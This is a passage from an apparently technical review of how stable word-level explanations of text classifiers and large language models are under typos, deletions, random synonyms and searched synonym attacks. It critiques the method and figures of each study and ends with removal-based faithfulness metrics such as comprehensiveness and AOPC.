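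The mild effect of synonym substitution is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. On two of the datasets, only about 16% to 18% of words could be replaced with a synonym, so a setting of 50% changed far fewer words than it did for masking. Some replacement rules were also loose, allowing "berry" for "fruit", swapping one determiner for another, and replacing proper names with random ones. Some of these edits change the meaning, which makes the small effect more impressive for those words, but they don't test robustness to synonyms.

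The experiment tested four gradient-based explainers: Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, the gradient multiplied by the input, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over copies of the input with slight random noise added. The researchers measured stability as the correlation between the explanations before and after the edit. At low noise levels, Integrated Gradients was the most stable overall on the three encoders, and SmoothGrad was generally more stable on GPT-2 and OPT. Guided backpropagation did badly on every model except OPT, where it did best. The OPT result needs checking, because the experiment's tables list identical figures, to three decimals, for guided backpropagation and gradient times input in every OPT comparison of plausibility with uncertainty. Two different methods should not produce identical figures throughout.

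SmoothGrad's explanations were stable on the two decoders, but they agreed poorly with the annotators' choices even before any edit, which makes their stability less useful.

Mask tokens disturbed ELECTRA's explanations most, unknown-word tokens disturbed RoBERTa's most, and leetspeak disturbed BERT's most. A likely reason for the first two results is that those tokens were very rare in the models' training. ELECTRA was trained to detect words that another network had substituted, in texts without masks, and RoBERTa's vocabulary can represent any string, so it almost never needs the unknown-word token. On the hate-speech data, leetspeak made several models more confident but less accurate, perhaps because people who post abuse disguise words this way and the models had learned to treat the disguise as a sign of abuse.

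The edits that disturbed explanations most generally also cut accuracy most, so some of the changes in the explanations may reflect real changes in the models' behaviour. The results are fairly reassuring about everyday noise in small models, because the edits a person might plausibly make, which exclude masking, had the smallest effects.

### Leave-one-out on encoders and large decoders

The 2024 experiment tested models of up to 350 million parameters and needed access to gradients, which companies that rent a model over the internet do not have. Zhang and colleagues at Workday, a business-software company, addressed both limits in a July 2026 paper for the industry track of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. They used leave-one-out throughout and compared BERT and RoBERTa with four decoders: Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion.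 For the decoders, they wrote a prompt asking for a label and computed each label's probability from the model's next-token probabilities.

The study used 200 texts from each of three datasets: film-review sentences, news items sorted into four topics, and full-length film reviews. Each text was edited under 18 settings, which gives 64,800 cases across the six models. The six types of edit were character swaps, character deletions, synonyms, word deletions, local shuffling and back-translation through German. Six types at three levels (5%, 10% and 20%) make 18 settings, so back-translation seems to be counted three times, although it has no level.

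| Model | Review sentences | News | Full reviews | Average flip rate | Average, label unchanged | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.413 | 0.422 | 0.590 | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.616 |
| RoBERTa | 0.282 | 0.504 | 0.607 | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.604 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.168 | 0.147 | 0.125 | 0.849 |
| Llama 8B | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.189 | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.850 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.146 | 0.051 | 0.159 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.866 |
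| Llama 70B | 0.102 | 0.031 | 0.115 | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.894 |

The top word changed, or flipped, in 47.0% of cases for encoders and 12.5% for decoders, a 73% reduction. The type of edit mattered as much as the type of model. Word deletion gave flip rates of 83.4% for encoders and 19.8% for decoders, and shuffling gave 69.2% and 22.1%. The rates for synonyms and back-translation were only about 3% and 2%. Zhang and colleagues give no separate rates for typos, only a decoder advantage of 72% to 74%. If the six edits count equally, the encoders' overall average implies a flip rate of roughly 62% for the two character-level edits.

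Larger decoders were more stable. The average flip rate fell from 0.149 for the two smallest to 0.119 at 14 billion parameters and 0.083 at 70 billion. This trend is based on only two models per family. Llama's flip rate fell by 45% with a nearly ninefold increase in size, while Qwen's fell by 19% when its size doubled. On review sentences, Qwen hardly improved (0.148 to 0.146).

The gap between encoders and decoders remained in cases where the predicted label stayed the same. The averages imply that when an edit did change a decoder's label, the top word changed roughly 55% to 70% of the time, far more often than when the label didn't change, as it should if the explanation is faithful.

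Zhang and colleagues also compared leave-one-out with LIME on 180 cases from BERT and the review sentences. The flip rate was 0.744 for LIME and 0.589 for leave-one-out. They attribute the instability to the encoder architecture rather than the choice of explainer, but the comparison cannot support this because it includes no decoder. It shows that both explainers are unstable on one encoder, but not whether LIME's explanations would also be more stable on the decoders. Part of LIME's flip rate presumably comes from its own sampling noise, but they report no repeat runs on unedited text that would measure this.

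The missing comparison would be useful because, in the 2024 results, the most stable explainer differed between the encoders and the small decoders. A test with a single explainer cannot distinguish a stable model from one that happens to suit that explainer.

### Size, architecture and training

The smallest decoder in the Workday study is 56 times as large as the larger encoder. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the July 2026 version that their comparison "does not fully isolate architecture from scale". An earlier version argued that the advantage was architectural because Qwen 7B and Llama 8B had similar results. But both models are decoders of similar size, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of scale. A proper test needs encoders and decoders of similar size, trained for the same task and tested with the same edits.

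How the models learned their task may also matter. The decoders followed a written instruction, whereas an encoder like BERT normally needs further training on labelled examples before it can classify text. The paper describes no such training for its encoders and gives no accuracy for them on the three datasets, though it notes that encoders met accuracy thresholds in Workday's applications.

This omission matters because the encoders' labels changed surprisingly little. RoBERTa's label consistency, rounded to three decimals, is 1.000 on all three datasets. With 3,600 cases per dataset, that means at most one label changed in each, even though the edits included removing a fifth of the words and scrambling a fifth of the characters. In the 2024 experiment, by contrast, RoBERTa's accuracy on review sentences fell steeply as the noise increased.

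One possible explanation is that the classifier's final layer was never trained. It would then give almost the same probabilities for every text, so its label would never change, and which word's removal moved the probability most would be down to chance. The encoders' low flip rate on synonyms does not fit this explanation well, since random rankings should change after almost any edit. Reporting the encoders' accuracy would show whether the explanation is correct.

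Zhang and colleagues call the combination of steady labels and unsteady explanations an "Inconsistency Paradox". They report that auditors of Workday's personnel and financial screening objected when correcting a typo changed the stated reason for a risk flag. That practical objection holds whatever caused the change, but the combination need not be paradoxical. A long film review may contain twenty phrases that each suggest a positive label, and leave-one-out gives each of them little credit, as in the two-adjective classifier. The scores are then so close together that a slight disturbance can change which word ranks first without changing the label.

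This would also explain the encoders' high flip rates on full reviews, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to bidirectional attention spreading importance over more words. But it would not explain why the decoders did so much better on the same reviews, unless something else kept their top word from changing.

Statistical noise is very unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 0.47 and 0.125. The 95% confidence interval for BERT on full reviews is 0.574 to 0.607, about the width that 3,600 independent cases would give. But the cases are 18 edits of each of 200 texts, so they aren't fully independent and the true interval is probably wider. This could affect close comparisons, such as Qwen 7B against Llama 8B.

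### What word positions and ties could do to the flip rate

The flip-rate formula in the Workday paper compares word positions, and deleting words shifts those positions. The paper has no link to code that would show whether the software corrected for this. If the software did not, many of the flips under word deletion would be false.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a text has *n* words, the tester deletes *m* of them at random, and the top word is equally likely to be anywhere. The top word keeps its position only if no deleted word stands at or before it. Leaving aside rare coincidences, the chance of a recorded flip is

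$$P(\text{flip}) = 1 - \frac{n-m}{n(m+1)}$$

for an explainer that ranks the remaining words exactly as before. The text lengths below are close to the averages for the three datasets.

| Words in text | 5% deleted | 10% deleted | 20% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 53% | 70% | 84% |
| 40 | 68% | 82% | 91% |
| 230 | 92% | 96% | 98% |

The nine figures average 82%. The encoders' flip rate under word deletion was 83.4%, so the formula as printed could produce nearly all of that average even if the explanations were perfectly stable.

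The decoders' 19.8% would then need another explanation, which could be ties. A large decoder may give a label a probability so close to 1 that removing any single word makes no recorded difference. Every word then scores zero, and a rule that breaks ties by picking the leftmost word makes the explanation look perfectly stable. If about three-quarters of the decoders' explanations were ties, and the rest were stable but compared by position, the flip rate under deletion would be about 20%.

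Exact ties require probabilities that match to the last recorded digit, which is more likely if the serving software rounds them. The paper does not report the number of ties. Zhang and colleagues worry that "peaked" confidence might create false stability, but their check keeps only the cases whose label stayed the same, so the most confident predictions remain in the sample.

Both points are inferences from the printed method, and other results in the paper count against them. Back-translation should move words around in a long review, so a comparison by position should record many flips, but the encoders' rate was about 0.03. That rate is also hard to explain if words were compared by spelling, because the top word would have had to come back from German unchanged 97% of the time in models that changed their top word after most typos. The translation may have returned nearly the same text,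 or the software may have matched words in a way the paper doesn't describe.

Shuffling is also a poor fit. If the edit moves 5%, 10% or 20% of the words, as the paper describes, the top word should move in only about 12% of texts on average, so position alone would explain only a small part of the encoders' 69%.

If the software matched words correctly, the decoder result is more impressive. Random deletion removes the top word itself in about 12% of cases, averaged over the three levels, which makes a flip unavoidable. Excluding those cases would leave only about 8 of the decoders' 19.8 percentage points as evidence of instability, compared with more than 70 of the encoders' 83.4. The published numbers could therefore reflect either very stable decoders or a scoring artefact. Anyone with the raw scores could determine which by matching the words, counting the ties and setting aside the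 texts that lost their top word.

For now, the synonym results are the easiest to interpret, because swapping one word for another doesn't shift the positions of the other words. In those results, encoders and decoders differ by less than one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless recommend larger decoders for audited uses, at up to 636 times BERT's cost, based on an average dominated by deletion, shuffling and typos.

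### Other measurements on large models

Few researchers have measured how random edits affect word-level explanations of large models. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which proposes an explainer for decoders, includes one test that avoids the position problem. The test compares explanations of active and passive versions of a sentence, pairing up the corresponding words before correlating their ranks.

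The paper also varies the settings that control how a decoder picks its next token, such as temperature, which sets how random the choice is. HETA's quality scores changed by less than 1% in the worst case, while those of competing explainers varied markedly. Varying these settings is a useful control for any test on text-generating models, because they can shift an explanation's score even when the input is unchanged. Zhang and colleagues addressed this risk by making the decoders' output deterministic.

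Explaining a prediction with units coarser than words can also make the explanation more stable. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) groups related evidence into concepts and ranks them. For 100 texts from each of seven datasets, the researchers misspelt 5% of the words or replaced them with rare synonyms. Kendall's correlation for the top three concepts stayed between 0.895 and 0.947.

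Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of three items lowers Kendall's correlation from 1 to 0.33. If no text's ranking changed more than this, between 8% and 16% of texts had such a swap. That is encouraging at a 5% noise level, but one concept can cover many words, so the ranking may stay the same while the words behind it change. The figures also don't measure whether the model used the concepts.

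*RobustExplain* (2026) tests explanations that language models write for product recommendations. It edits the record of a user's past behaviour rather than the wording of a text, and finds stability scores of around 0.50, with only limited gains from larger models. Model size had a much stronger effect in the Workday study, although free-text explanations and word scores are too different to compare directly.

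Shuffling the record lowered stability most. The explanations were most stable, at 0.541, under an edit that imitates a drift in the user's tastes. This is hard to count as a success, because a recommendation explained by someone's tastes should change when those tastes change.

The labels in the Workday study changed little under noise, but classification is an easy test of robustness. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, inserting filler words left Llama 8B's accuracy on mathematics problems almost unchanged, at 70.9% against 69.8%, while keyboard typos at 10% severity lowered it to 51.8%. At 70 billion parameters, swapped letters still lowered accuracy on mathematics by 13 points, though accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions was stable. The newer commercial models in the study showed the same pattern even when they reasoned at length before answering. For tasks like these,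 a stability test would have to discard many texts because the answer had changed, and the flip rates from classifying news and film reviews are a poor guide to the texts that remain.

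## Synonym substitutions chosen to change the explanation most

Random edits show what usually happens to an explanation. To find the worst that can happen, a tester searches many possible edits for the one that changes the explanation most. Most of these searches replace words with synonyms, and they solve roughly the same problem:

$$\max_{\tilde s}\; d\bigl[A(\tilde s), A(s)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad y(\tilde s) = y(s), \quad \mathrm{sim}(\tilde s, s) \ge \delta, \quad m \le \varepsilon n$$

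Here *y* is the predicted label, sim is a score for how close two texts are in meaning, *n* is the number of words and *m* is the number replaced. The tester chooses the limits δ and ε. The better-known attacks on classifiers aim to change the label, so the search can stop once the label changes. A search against an explanation has no such natural stopping point, so it runs until it has replaced as many words as allowed or until the similarity between explanations falls below a threshold chosen by the tester.

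Trying every edit is impractical because a 22-word sentence with 15 candidate synonyms per word offers about 370 million ways to replace exactly four words. Most searches are therefore greedy. They change one word at a time and keep the replacement that changes the explanation most. This takes about 80 explanations for the same sentence, but it can miss a pair of substitutions that has a large effect only in combination. The change a greedy search finds is a lower bound on the largest possible change, and a failed search doesn't prove that an explanation is stable.

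### TextExplanationFooler

Ivankay and colleagues call their search TextExplanationFooler (TEF). It sees the model's outputs and the explanations, but not the model's internal workings. It proceeds as follows:

1. Replace each word in turn with an all-zero embedding, recompute the explanation and record how far it has moved. Sort the words by this distance, largest first.
2. Take the next word on the list, skipping stop words such as "the" and "of". Look up its 15 nearest neighbours in a set of word embeddings that researchers have adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
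3. Discard any neighbour that is a different part of speech.
4. Try each remaining candidate in the sentence. If the label stays the same and the explanation is further from the original than any found so far, keep the candidate.
5. Return to step 2 until the share of replaced words reaches the limit.

The distance between the two lists of scores is (1 − *r*)/2, where *r* is their Pearson correlation. TEF never inserts or deletes words, so each word in the edited text corresponds to one in the original. The loop doesn't check whether the whole sentence keeps its meaning. Ivankay and colleagues measured that only afterwards, with a sentence encoder, a network that turns sentences into lists of numbers that software can compare.

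Ivankay and colleagues tested gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and attention weights on six kinds of network, including BERT and RoBERTa. The five datasets ranged from film-review sentences averaging 22 words to news articles averaging 919. The baseline was a random attack that replaces words in random order with random synonyms, using the same filters for stop words and parts of speech as TEF. For every dataset, model and explainer, TEF lowered the correlation between explanations more than the random attack did. No architecture was clearly more robust under gradient saliency or Integrated Gradients. Attention weights were more robust in the transformers (the family that includes BERT) than in the older recurrent network, though within BERT they were more fragile in the later layers than in the early ones.

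In one news item, three replacements lowered the Pearson correlation to −0.07, while the model's confidence in the label "World" fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. In a film review, replacing "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage" lowered the correlation to 0.18, while confidence stayed at 0.99.

Ivankay and colleagues randomised the word ranking and the synonym choice separately to see how much each contributed. The search did slightly worse than the full version when it took words in random order but still chose the most damaging synonym. It did only slightly better than the fully random attack when it kept TEF's word order but chose synonyms at random. The choice of synonym therefore mattered more than the choice of word. This is plausible because step 4 measures the effect of each actual replacement, while step 1 ranks words by the effect of removing them, which may be a poor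 guide to the effect of replacing them. The ranking also mattered less as the limit on replacements rose, since a search that may replace many words will reach most of them in any order.

### XAIFooler and the rule that spares the top words

A search that may replace any word can easily change an explanation by replacing its highest-ranked words. If "gorgeous" ranks first and the search replaces it, "gorgeous" must disappear from the new explanation, however well the explainer works. It may also be reasonable for the model to weigh the new word differently. Burger and colleagues raise this objection to earlier searches, and their own search, XAIFooler, does not replace the highest-ranked words.

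XAIFooler attacks LIME. It protects the stop words and the top *k* words of the original explanation from replacement, then sorts the remaining words by how much the prediction changes when each is deleted. For each word, it tries neighbours in an embedding space that pass a part-of-speech filter. It keeps a replacement if the rank-biased overlap between the two explanations decreases and at least one protected word falls in rank. Because the protected words stay in the text, a tester can compare their ranks in the two explanations without having to match synonyms. In one patient's description, the search replaced "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently". "Joint", from "joint pain", fell from third place to eleventh, and the predicted diagnosis stayed the same.

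LIME's explanations vary between runs even on unedited text, so Burger and colleagues compared three conditions: rerunning LIME with no edit, replacing random words with random neighbours, and running XAIFooler. The table shows the share of top-ranked words that remained top-ranked, averaged here over BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT.

| Texts | Average words | Top words compared | Rerun, no edit | Random synonyms | XAIFooler |
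|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 230 | 5 | 83% | 81% | 73% |
| Symptom descriptions | 29 | 3 | 83% | 81% | 71% |
| Tweets | 11 | 2 | 90% | 75% | 73% |

On the two longer kinds of text, random synonyms changed the explanations little more than a rerun did, while searched synonyms removed a further 8 to 9 percentage points. On tweets, random synonyms did almost as much damage as searched ones. Part of the reason must be the limit on replacements, which is 10% of the words with a minimum of three in the main text, but 20% rounded up in the appendix. These rules allow 23 and 46 replacements in a 230-word review, but both allow three in an 11-word tweet, which is more than a quarter of the text. The paper also doesn't specify whether the random attack had to spare the top words. If it didn't, some of the loss on tweets comes from replacing those words.

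Choosing which words to replace mattered more in XAIFooler's ablation than in TEF's. Burger and colleagues measured how far the top words moved in rank, averaged over all datasets and models. The figure was 3.51 when both the word order and the replacements were random, 4.63 when the search chose only the replacements, and 6.11 when it chose both. The share of top words that stayed at the top was 79% in both random-order versions and 73% when the search chose both. Burger and colleagues did not test chosen words with random replacements, so it is unclear from these figures which choice matters more for LIME.

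In *Can We Really Trust Explanations?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues used a search that replaced a fixed number of words in film reviews, choosing the most damaging substitute each time. With one word replaced, the Spearman correlation for Integrated Gradients on BERT was 0.71 when the search took words in order of their effect on the prediction and 0.80 when it took them in random order. With two words replaced, the difference fell to 0.06. The choice of word seems to matter most when the search can replace very few.

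### Candidates from a language model

TEF takes substitutes from a list of each word's neighbours, which doesn't account for the sentence the word is in. In the instruction "press the delete key", it replaced "press" with "newspaper". To address this, Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022) use a search called TransformerExplanationAttack (TEA) in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*. TEA ranks words as TEF does, but then masks them and uses DistilBERT, a model trained to fill gaps in text, to generate 15 candidates for each. In the same example, TEA replaced "press" with "hit".

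They also changed the score. A large change in the explanation is worse if the edit was slight, so they divide one distance by the other:

$$k(s) = \max_{\tilde s} \frac{d\bigl[A(\tilde s), A(s)\bigr]}{d_s(\tilde s, s)}$$

The denominator *d*ₛ is a distance between the two texts, measured with sentence encoders or by the rise in perplexity, which is a measure of how unlikely the text is under a language model. This is a text version of the ratio that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used for images. A high *k* means low stability. For "hit the delete key", the correlation between explanations was −0.05, the similarity of the texts was 0.98 and *k* was 30. For "newspaper the delete key", the correlation was 0.6, the similarity was 0.8 and *k* was 1.1.

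Across 16 pairings of model and explainer on each of five datasets, TEA changed explanations more than TEF did, and its edited texts scored at least as close to the originals as TEF's. Over the full range of edit sizes, it raised the estimate of *k* by about 30% to 50% in most cases when text distance was measured with a sentence encoder, and by 50% to 150% when it was measured with perplexity. The perplexity result is less impressive than it looks, because one language model picked the words and another judged their fluency. The ratio *k* is also very sensitive to small text distances. A similarity of 0.99 instead of 0.98 would roughly double it with no change in the explanation.

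Atmakuri and colleagues had also tried using BERT to suggest replacement words, but dropped it because many of its suggestions fit the context and were unrelated to the original word. TEA has the same weakness. It changed the headline "peek at the week: ben vs. the streak" to "peek at the playoffs: ben vs. the steelers". The article is about Ben Roethlisberger, who was the Steelers' quarterback, so the new headline wrongly sets him against his own team, yet the similarity score was 0.97.

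### Searching for the fewest edits

An explanation that changes after one substitution is less stable than one that changes only after six, but a search allowed a fixed number of substitutions may report the same result for both. Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, therefore stopped the search as soon as the explanation's similarity to the original fell below a threshold, and counted the replaced words. They compared the greedy search from XAIFooler with a genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm keeps ten edited versions of a text. In each of up to ten rounds, it discards the half that changed the explanation least, combines the start of one remaining version with the end of another, and makes further substitutions.

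The target was again LIME. With rank-biased overlap at *p* = 0.5 and a threshold of 50%, the genetic search succeeded on 50% of symptom descriptions, compared with 22% for the greedy search. On tweets the rates were close, at 47% and 45%. Both searches found at least one text in each dataset where a single substitution was enough. In a tweet about dogs, replacing "play" with "toy" lowered the similarity to 28.9% and moved "tennis" from seventh place to first. A version with three more replacements had a similarity of 26.5%, only 2.4 percentage points lower.

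The evidence that the genetic search needs fewer edits is mixed. Under a Jaccard index weighted by LIME's scores, the easiest symptom description took three replacements with the genetic search and six with the greedy one. But in the 50%-threshold comparison above, successful genetic searches on symptom descriptions replaced 8% of the words on average, while successful greedy searches replaced only 4%. This is probably because the greedy search succeeded only on the easier texts. A fair comparison would count edits only on the texts where both succeeded.

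The samples were also small. Burger and Walter describe 20 texts per dataset, but most of the printed success rates are consistent with 17 tweets and 20 symptom descriptions for the genetic search, and 20 tweets and 23 symptom descriptions for the greedy one. If those were the actual sample sizes, the two searches did not run on exactly the same texts, and a difference of a few percentage points between them is not meaningful.

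### The 500-sample objection

*Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presented ExplainFooler, one of the earliest searches for synonym substitutions that change the explanation most. It starts with the words whose deletion changes the prediction most and tries up to 50 neighbours for each. The baseline picks at random from the same candidate texts, so it also replaces important words.

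When up to 10% of the words in a film-review sentence were replaced, Integrated Gradients explanations of DistilBERT had an average Spearman correlation with the original explanation of 0.65 for synonyms chosen to change the explanation most and 0.80 for random synonyms. With 40% to 50% of the words replaced, the correlations were 0.31 and 0.47. With up to 10% replaced, LIME's correlations were almost the same as those for Integrated Gradients, at 0.64 and 0.79. For both methods at this level, replacing important words with random synonyms lowered the correlation by about 0.2, and choosing the synonyms to change the explanation lowered it by a further 0.15.

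The results also depend on what the search optimises. The figures above come from a search that maximised the ordinary distance between the two lists of scores. A search designed to move the "centre of mass" of the scores along the sentence reached only 0.78 for Integrated Gradients, barely different from random. Burger and colleagues found the same with LIME, where their centre-of-mass search hit its target quickly but often barely changed the word ranking.

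Burger and colleagues object that 500 damaged copies per explanation are too few for LIME. This doesn't affect Sinha and colleagues' results for Integrated Gradients, which involves no sampling. The objection is also weaker for their LIME results, because they ran LIME on review sentences and news items, not full reviews, and Burger and colleagues found that short texts need far fewer copies than the default 5,000.

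However, sampling noise makes a search overestimate the effect of a substitution, a bias that random selection doesn't have. Suppose 50 candidates all have the same true effect on the explanation, and each measurement contains some random error. The search keeps the largest measurement, which will on average be more than two standard deviations above the true effect. Part of the gap between 0.64 and 0.79 could therefore come from the search selecting measurements with large errors.

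The same problem affects XAIFooler and the genetic search if LIME draws new random deletions on each call, even though they use more copies. Comparing the best of dozens of attempts with a single rerun on unedited text is too lenient. The tester could instead run LIME on the unedited text an equal number of times and compare the search with the rerun that changes the explanation most. With less computation, the tester could explain the text the search selected again with fresh draws and report that result.

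### Misspelling, synonyms, inflection and deletion

Atmakuri and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to explain RoBERTa's predictions on 872 film-review sentences. They compared four kinds of edit, including inflection, which changes a word's form, such as its tense or number. An attack succeeded if the label stayed the same and the cosine similarity between the explanations before and after the edit fell below a threshold.

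| Edit | Average words changed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 1.8 | 86.0% |
| Synonym | 1.6 | 67.1% |
| Inflection | 2.0 | 39.5% |
| Deletion | 3.0 | 32.1% |

Atmakuri and colleagues conclude that Integrated Gradients is not robust to misspellings and synonyms but is "largely robust" to their word deletions. These results don't show which edits affect explanations more, because the edits were applied to different words. The misspelling attack changed the word with the highest score in the explanation, while the deletion attack removed the words with the lowest scores. When it removed only the lowest-scoring word, it succeeded on 7% of sentences. Deleting a word with almost no weight in an explanation should change the explanation very little, so this design would produce a low success rate in almost any case.

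They point out both effects themselves and suggest that a misspelt top word may pass its score on to its neighbours. A stability test can't delete the important words, because deleting "gorgeous" from a review changes what the review says, but it can misspell them, because a misspelt "gorgeous" is still readable. A tester could misspell the lowest-scoring word as well. If that also succeeded on most sentences, the misspelling itself would be the cause, but if the success rate fell to around 7%, the cause would be the choice of word.

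Atmakuri and colleagues found that synonym substitution changed explanations more than deletion did, whereas in the Workday experiment random deletion changed the encoders' top word far more often than synonyms did. Atmakuri and colleagues deleted the words least likely to matter and searched for the synonyms most likely to change the explanation. The two studies also score changes differently, but the choice of edits alone could explain the opposite results.

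### Whether the substitutes keep the meaning

All these results depend on the edited text meaning the same as the original. In the news item that Ivankay and colleagues use as their opening example, Romanians "pitch rumsfeld on base location", and TEF replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton". The Romanians wanted to talk to Donald Rumsfeld about a military base because he was the US defence secretary, so changing the name changes the event being reported. A model may well have learned different associations for the two names, and if so, a faithful explanation should change.

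TEF repeatedly made poor substitutions. Its most common replacement for "reuters" in the news data was "goldman", and for "oil" it was "tar". In film reviews, it usually replaced "movie" with "cinematographic", an adjective that the part-of-speech filter should have rejected. Embeddings place words close together when people use them in similar contexts. The adjustment for synonyms pushes antonyms apart, but it leaves the names of two politicians or two joints close together. In an example from Burger and Walter, the greedy search replaced "knees" with "hips" in a patient's description of a rash, although the location of a rash can matter to a diagnosis.

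Similarity scores for whole texts don't reliably catch such errors. One wrong name among 40 words barely changes a sentence encoder's output, as the Steelers headline shows, and the check becomes less sensitive as texts get longer.

Substitutions can preserve the predicted label and still lower the model's confidence. ExplainFooler turned "a sometimes tedious film" into "a occasionally exasperating flick" in three steps, and DistilBERT's confidence that the review was negative fell from 0.98 to 0.57. But lower confidence can't explain all of the results Sinha and colleagues report. RoBERTa's average confidence stayed at 0.98 through four replacements, and its explanations still changed about as much as DistilBERT's when ExplainFooler replaced up to 10% of the words.

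Unusually, Yang and colleagues had people check whether the substitutions preserved meaning. Four postgraduates rated how similar each edited review was in meaning to its original, on a scale of 1 (low), 2 (medium) and 3 (high). Average ratings were 2.72 to 2.82 after one replacement and 2.12 to 2.41 after three. Yang and colleagues present this as evidence that the meaning was unchanged. That is reasonable for one replacement, but after three the average was closer to medium than to high. They acknowledge the decline and advise testers to limit the number of replacements.

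A mean rating of 2.75 can also hide important failures. One pair in eight could score 1 and the rest 3, and the pairs with low ratings may be the ones whose explanations changed most. Yang and colleagues do not report whether the ratings were related to the change in explanations, or how far the raters agreed. Discarding every pair that the raters reject and recalculating the results would be more informative.

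The comparison of explainers is probably more reliable than the absolute figures, since the ratings were almost the same for all five. When one word in a review sentence was replaced, the Spearman correlations on BERT were 0.80 for LIME, 0.71 for Integrated Gradients, 0.64 for leave-one-out, 0.55 for SmoothGrad and 0.48 for the plain gradient multiplied by the input. The order was the same on full reviews and on a recurrent network. LIME did worse than gradient methods on images and had a higher flip rate than leave-one-out in the Workday comparison, so it may not rank first with other edits and scores.

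### Why searched synonyms look dangerous and random ones harmless

Much of the difference is arithmetic. Suppose that 3% of the available substitutes would change the top word of an explanation. A random substitute then does so 3% of the time. A search that tries *K* candidates succeeds if any of them works, which has probability

$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.03)^K$$

if the candidates are independent. With 15 candidates for each of four words, *K* is 60 and *P* is 84%. The same explainer, model and synonyms would therefore look very stable in a random test and very fragile in a searched one, and both results would be correct.

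Real candidate substitutes are not independent. If all the damaging ones belonged to 3% of the texts, a search would succeed only on those texts and the success rate would stay at 3%. Burger and colleagues found that some documents were much easier to manipulate than others, so the actual rate lies between 3% and the rate expected if candidates were independent. Text length also matters. In a long review, a search can try hundreds of words, while a random edit will probably change an unimportant one. In a short tweet, almost any word matters, which is consistent with the small gap between random and searched synonyms in the XAIFooler results.

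A search can also select bad synonyms from its list of candidates. If two of the 15 candidates for a word change the meaning, and those two change the explanation most, a random pick will choose one of them 13% of the time and the search will choose one every time. Bad synonyms can't fully explain the search's effect, at least by automatic measures. For DistilBERT on tweets, XAIFooler's texts had a similarity of 0.89 to the originals and a perplexity of 359, compared with 0.81 and 618 for randomly edited texts. Some damaging substitutions are also good English. "Hit the delete key" is a fair paraphrase, and none of the explainers in that experiment uses sampling, though a correlation over such a short sentence can vary widely. Replacing "good" with "nice" in "good job" reduced the similarity of LIME's explanations to 41.5%.

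The results suggesting that random synonyms change explanations little mostly concern the top-ranked word or the top few. But in the ExplainFooler tests, replacing important words, up to a tenth of all words, with random synonyms lowered the correlation over the whole ranking to about 0.8.

For short texts, a tester could measure both the average and the largest change in the explanation by trying every single-word substitution. A 22-word sentence with 15 candidates per word has at most 330 of these, few enough to compute an explanation for each. If people first removed the candidates that change the sentence's meaning, the average would describe the effect of ordinary rewording, and the largest change would show how much someone could alter the explanation by deliberately choosing one word.

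## Removing the words an explanation ranks highest or lowest

A removal test can take out the words an explanation ranks highest or the words it ranks lowest. If the explanation is faithful, the model's confidence in its label should fall sharply without the top words and hardly at all without the bottom words.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two standard scores for this test, come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's confidence in its predicted label for text *x*, and let *r*ₖ be the *k* words that the explanation ranks highest. Then

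$$\mathrm{comp}_k = f(x) - f(x \setminus r_k), \qquad \mathrm{suff}_k = f(x) - f(r_k)$$

The first score removes the top words, so a high value is good. The second keeps only them, so a low value is good.

Both depend on *k*. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which researchers first used on images, averages over it. In the form that Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, use, the tester removes the *N* words one after another, highest-ranked first, and averages the falls:

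$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl[f(x) - f(x \setminus r_i)\bigr]$$

Removing the lowest-ranked words first and taking the same average gives the corresponding score for sufficiency.

In the earlier two-adjective classifier, confidence for "a gorgeous, high-spirited musical" is 0.9 if either adjective remains and 0.5 if both are removed. Shapley values rank the two adjectives first, so removing the top-ranked word leaves confidence unchanged, while removing the top two lowers it to 0.5.

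| Words removed | Confidence | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| gorgeous | 0.9 | 0 |
| gorgeous, high-spirited | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| gorgeous, high-spirited, a | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| all four | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The AOPC is 1.2/4, or 0.30. Removing the words in reverse order lowers confidence only at the last step, which gives an AOPC of 0.10. Leave-one-out gives all four words the same score, and removing them from left to right gives an AOPC of 0.20. In this example, the test correctly scores the Shapley explanation higher.

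Papers compute the average in different ways. DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, include a step with nothing removed, and divide by six. Adding that step to the example would lower the AOPC from 0.30 to 0.24.

### How many words to remove

With *k* = 1, every explanation of the two-adjective classifier gets a comprehensiveness of zero, because removing any single word leaves the output unchanged. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, make the same point with "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where removing any one adjective would probably leave the label unchanged. With *k* = 2, the score separates explanations that pick both adjectives from those that don't. With *k* = 3, an explanation can pick the irrelevant word "a" along with both adjectives and still get the highest score. A larger *k* also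 removes more of the sentence from the model's input.

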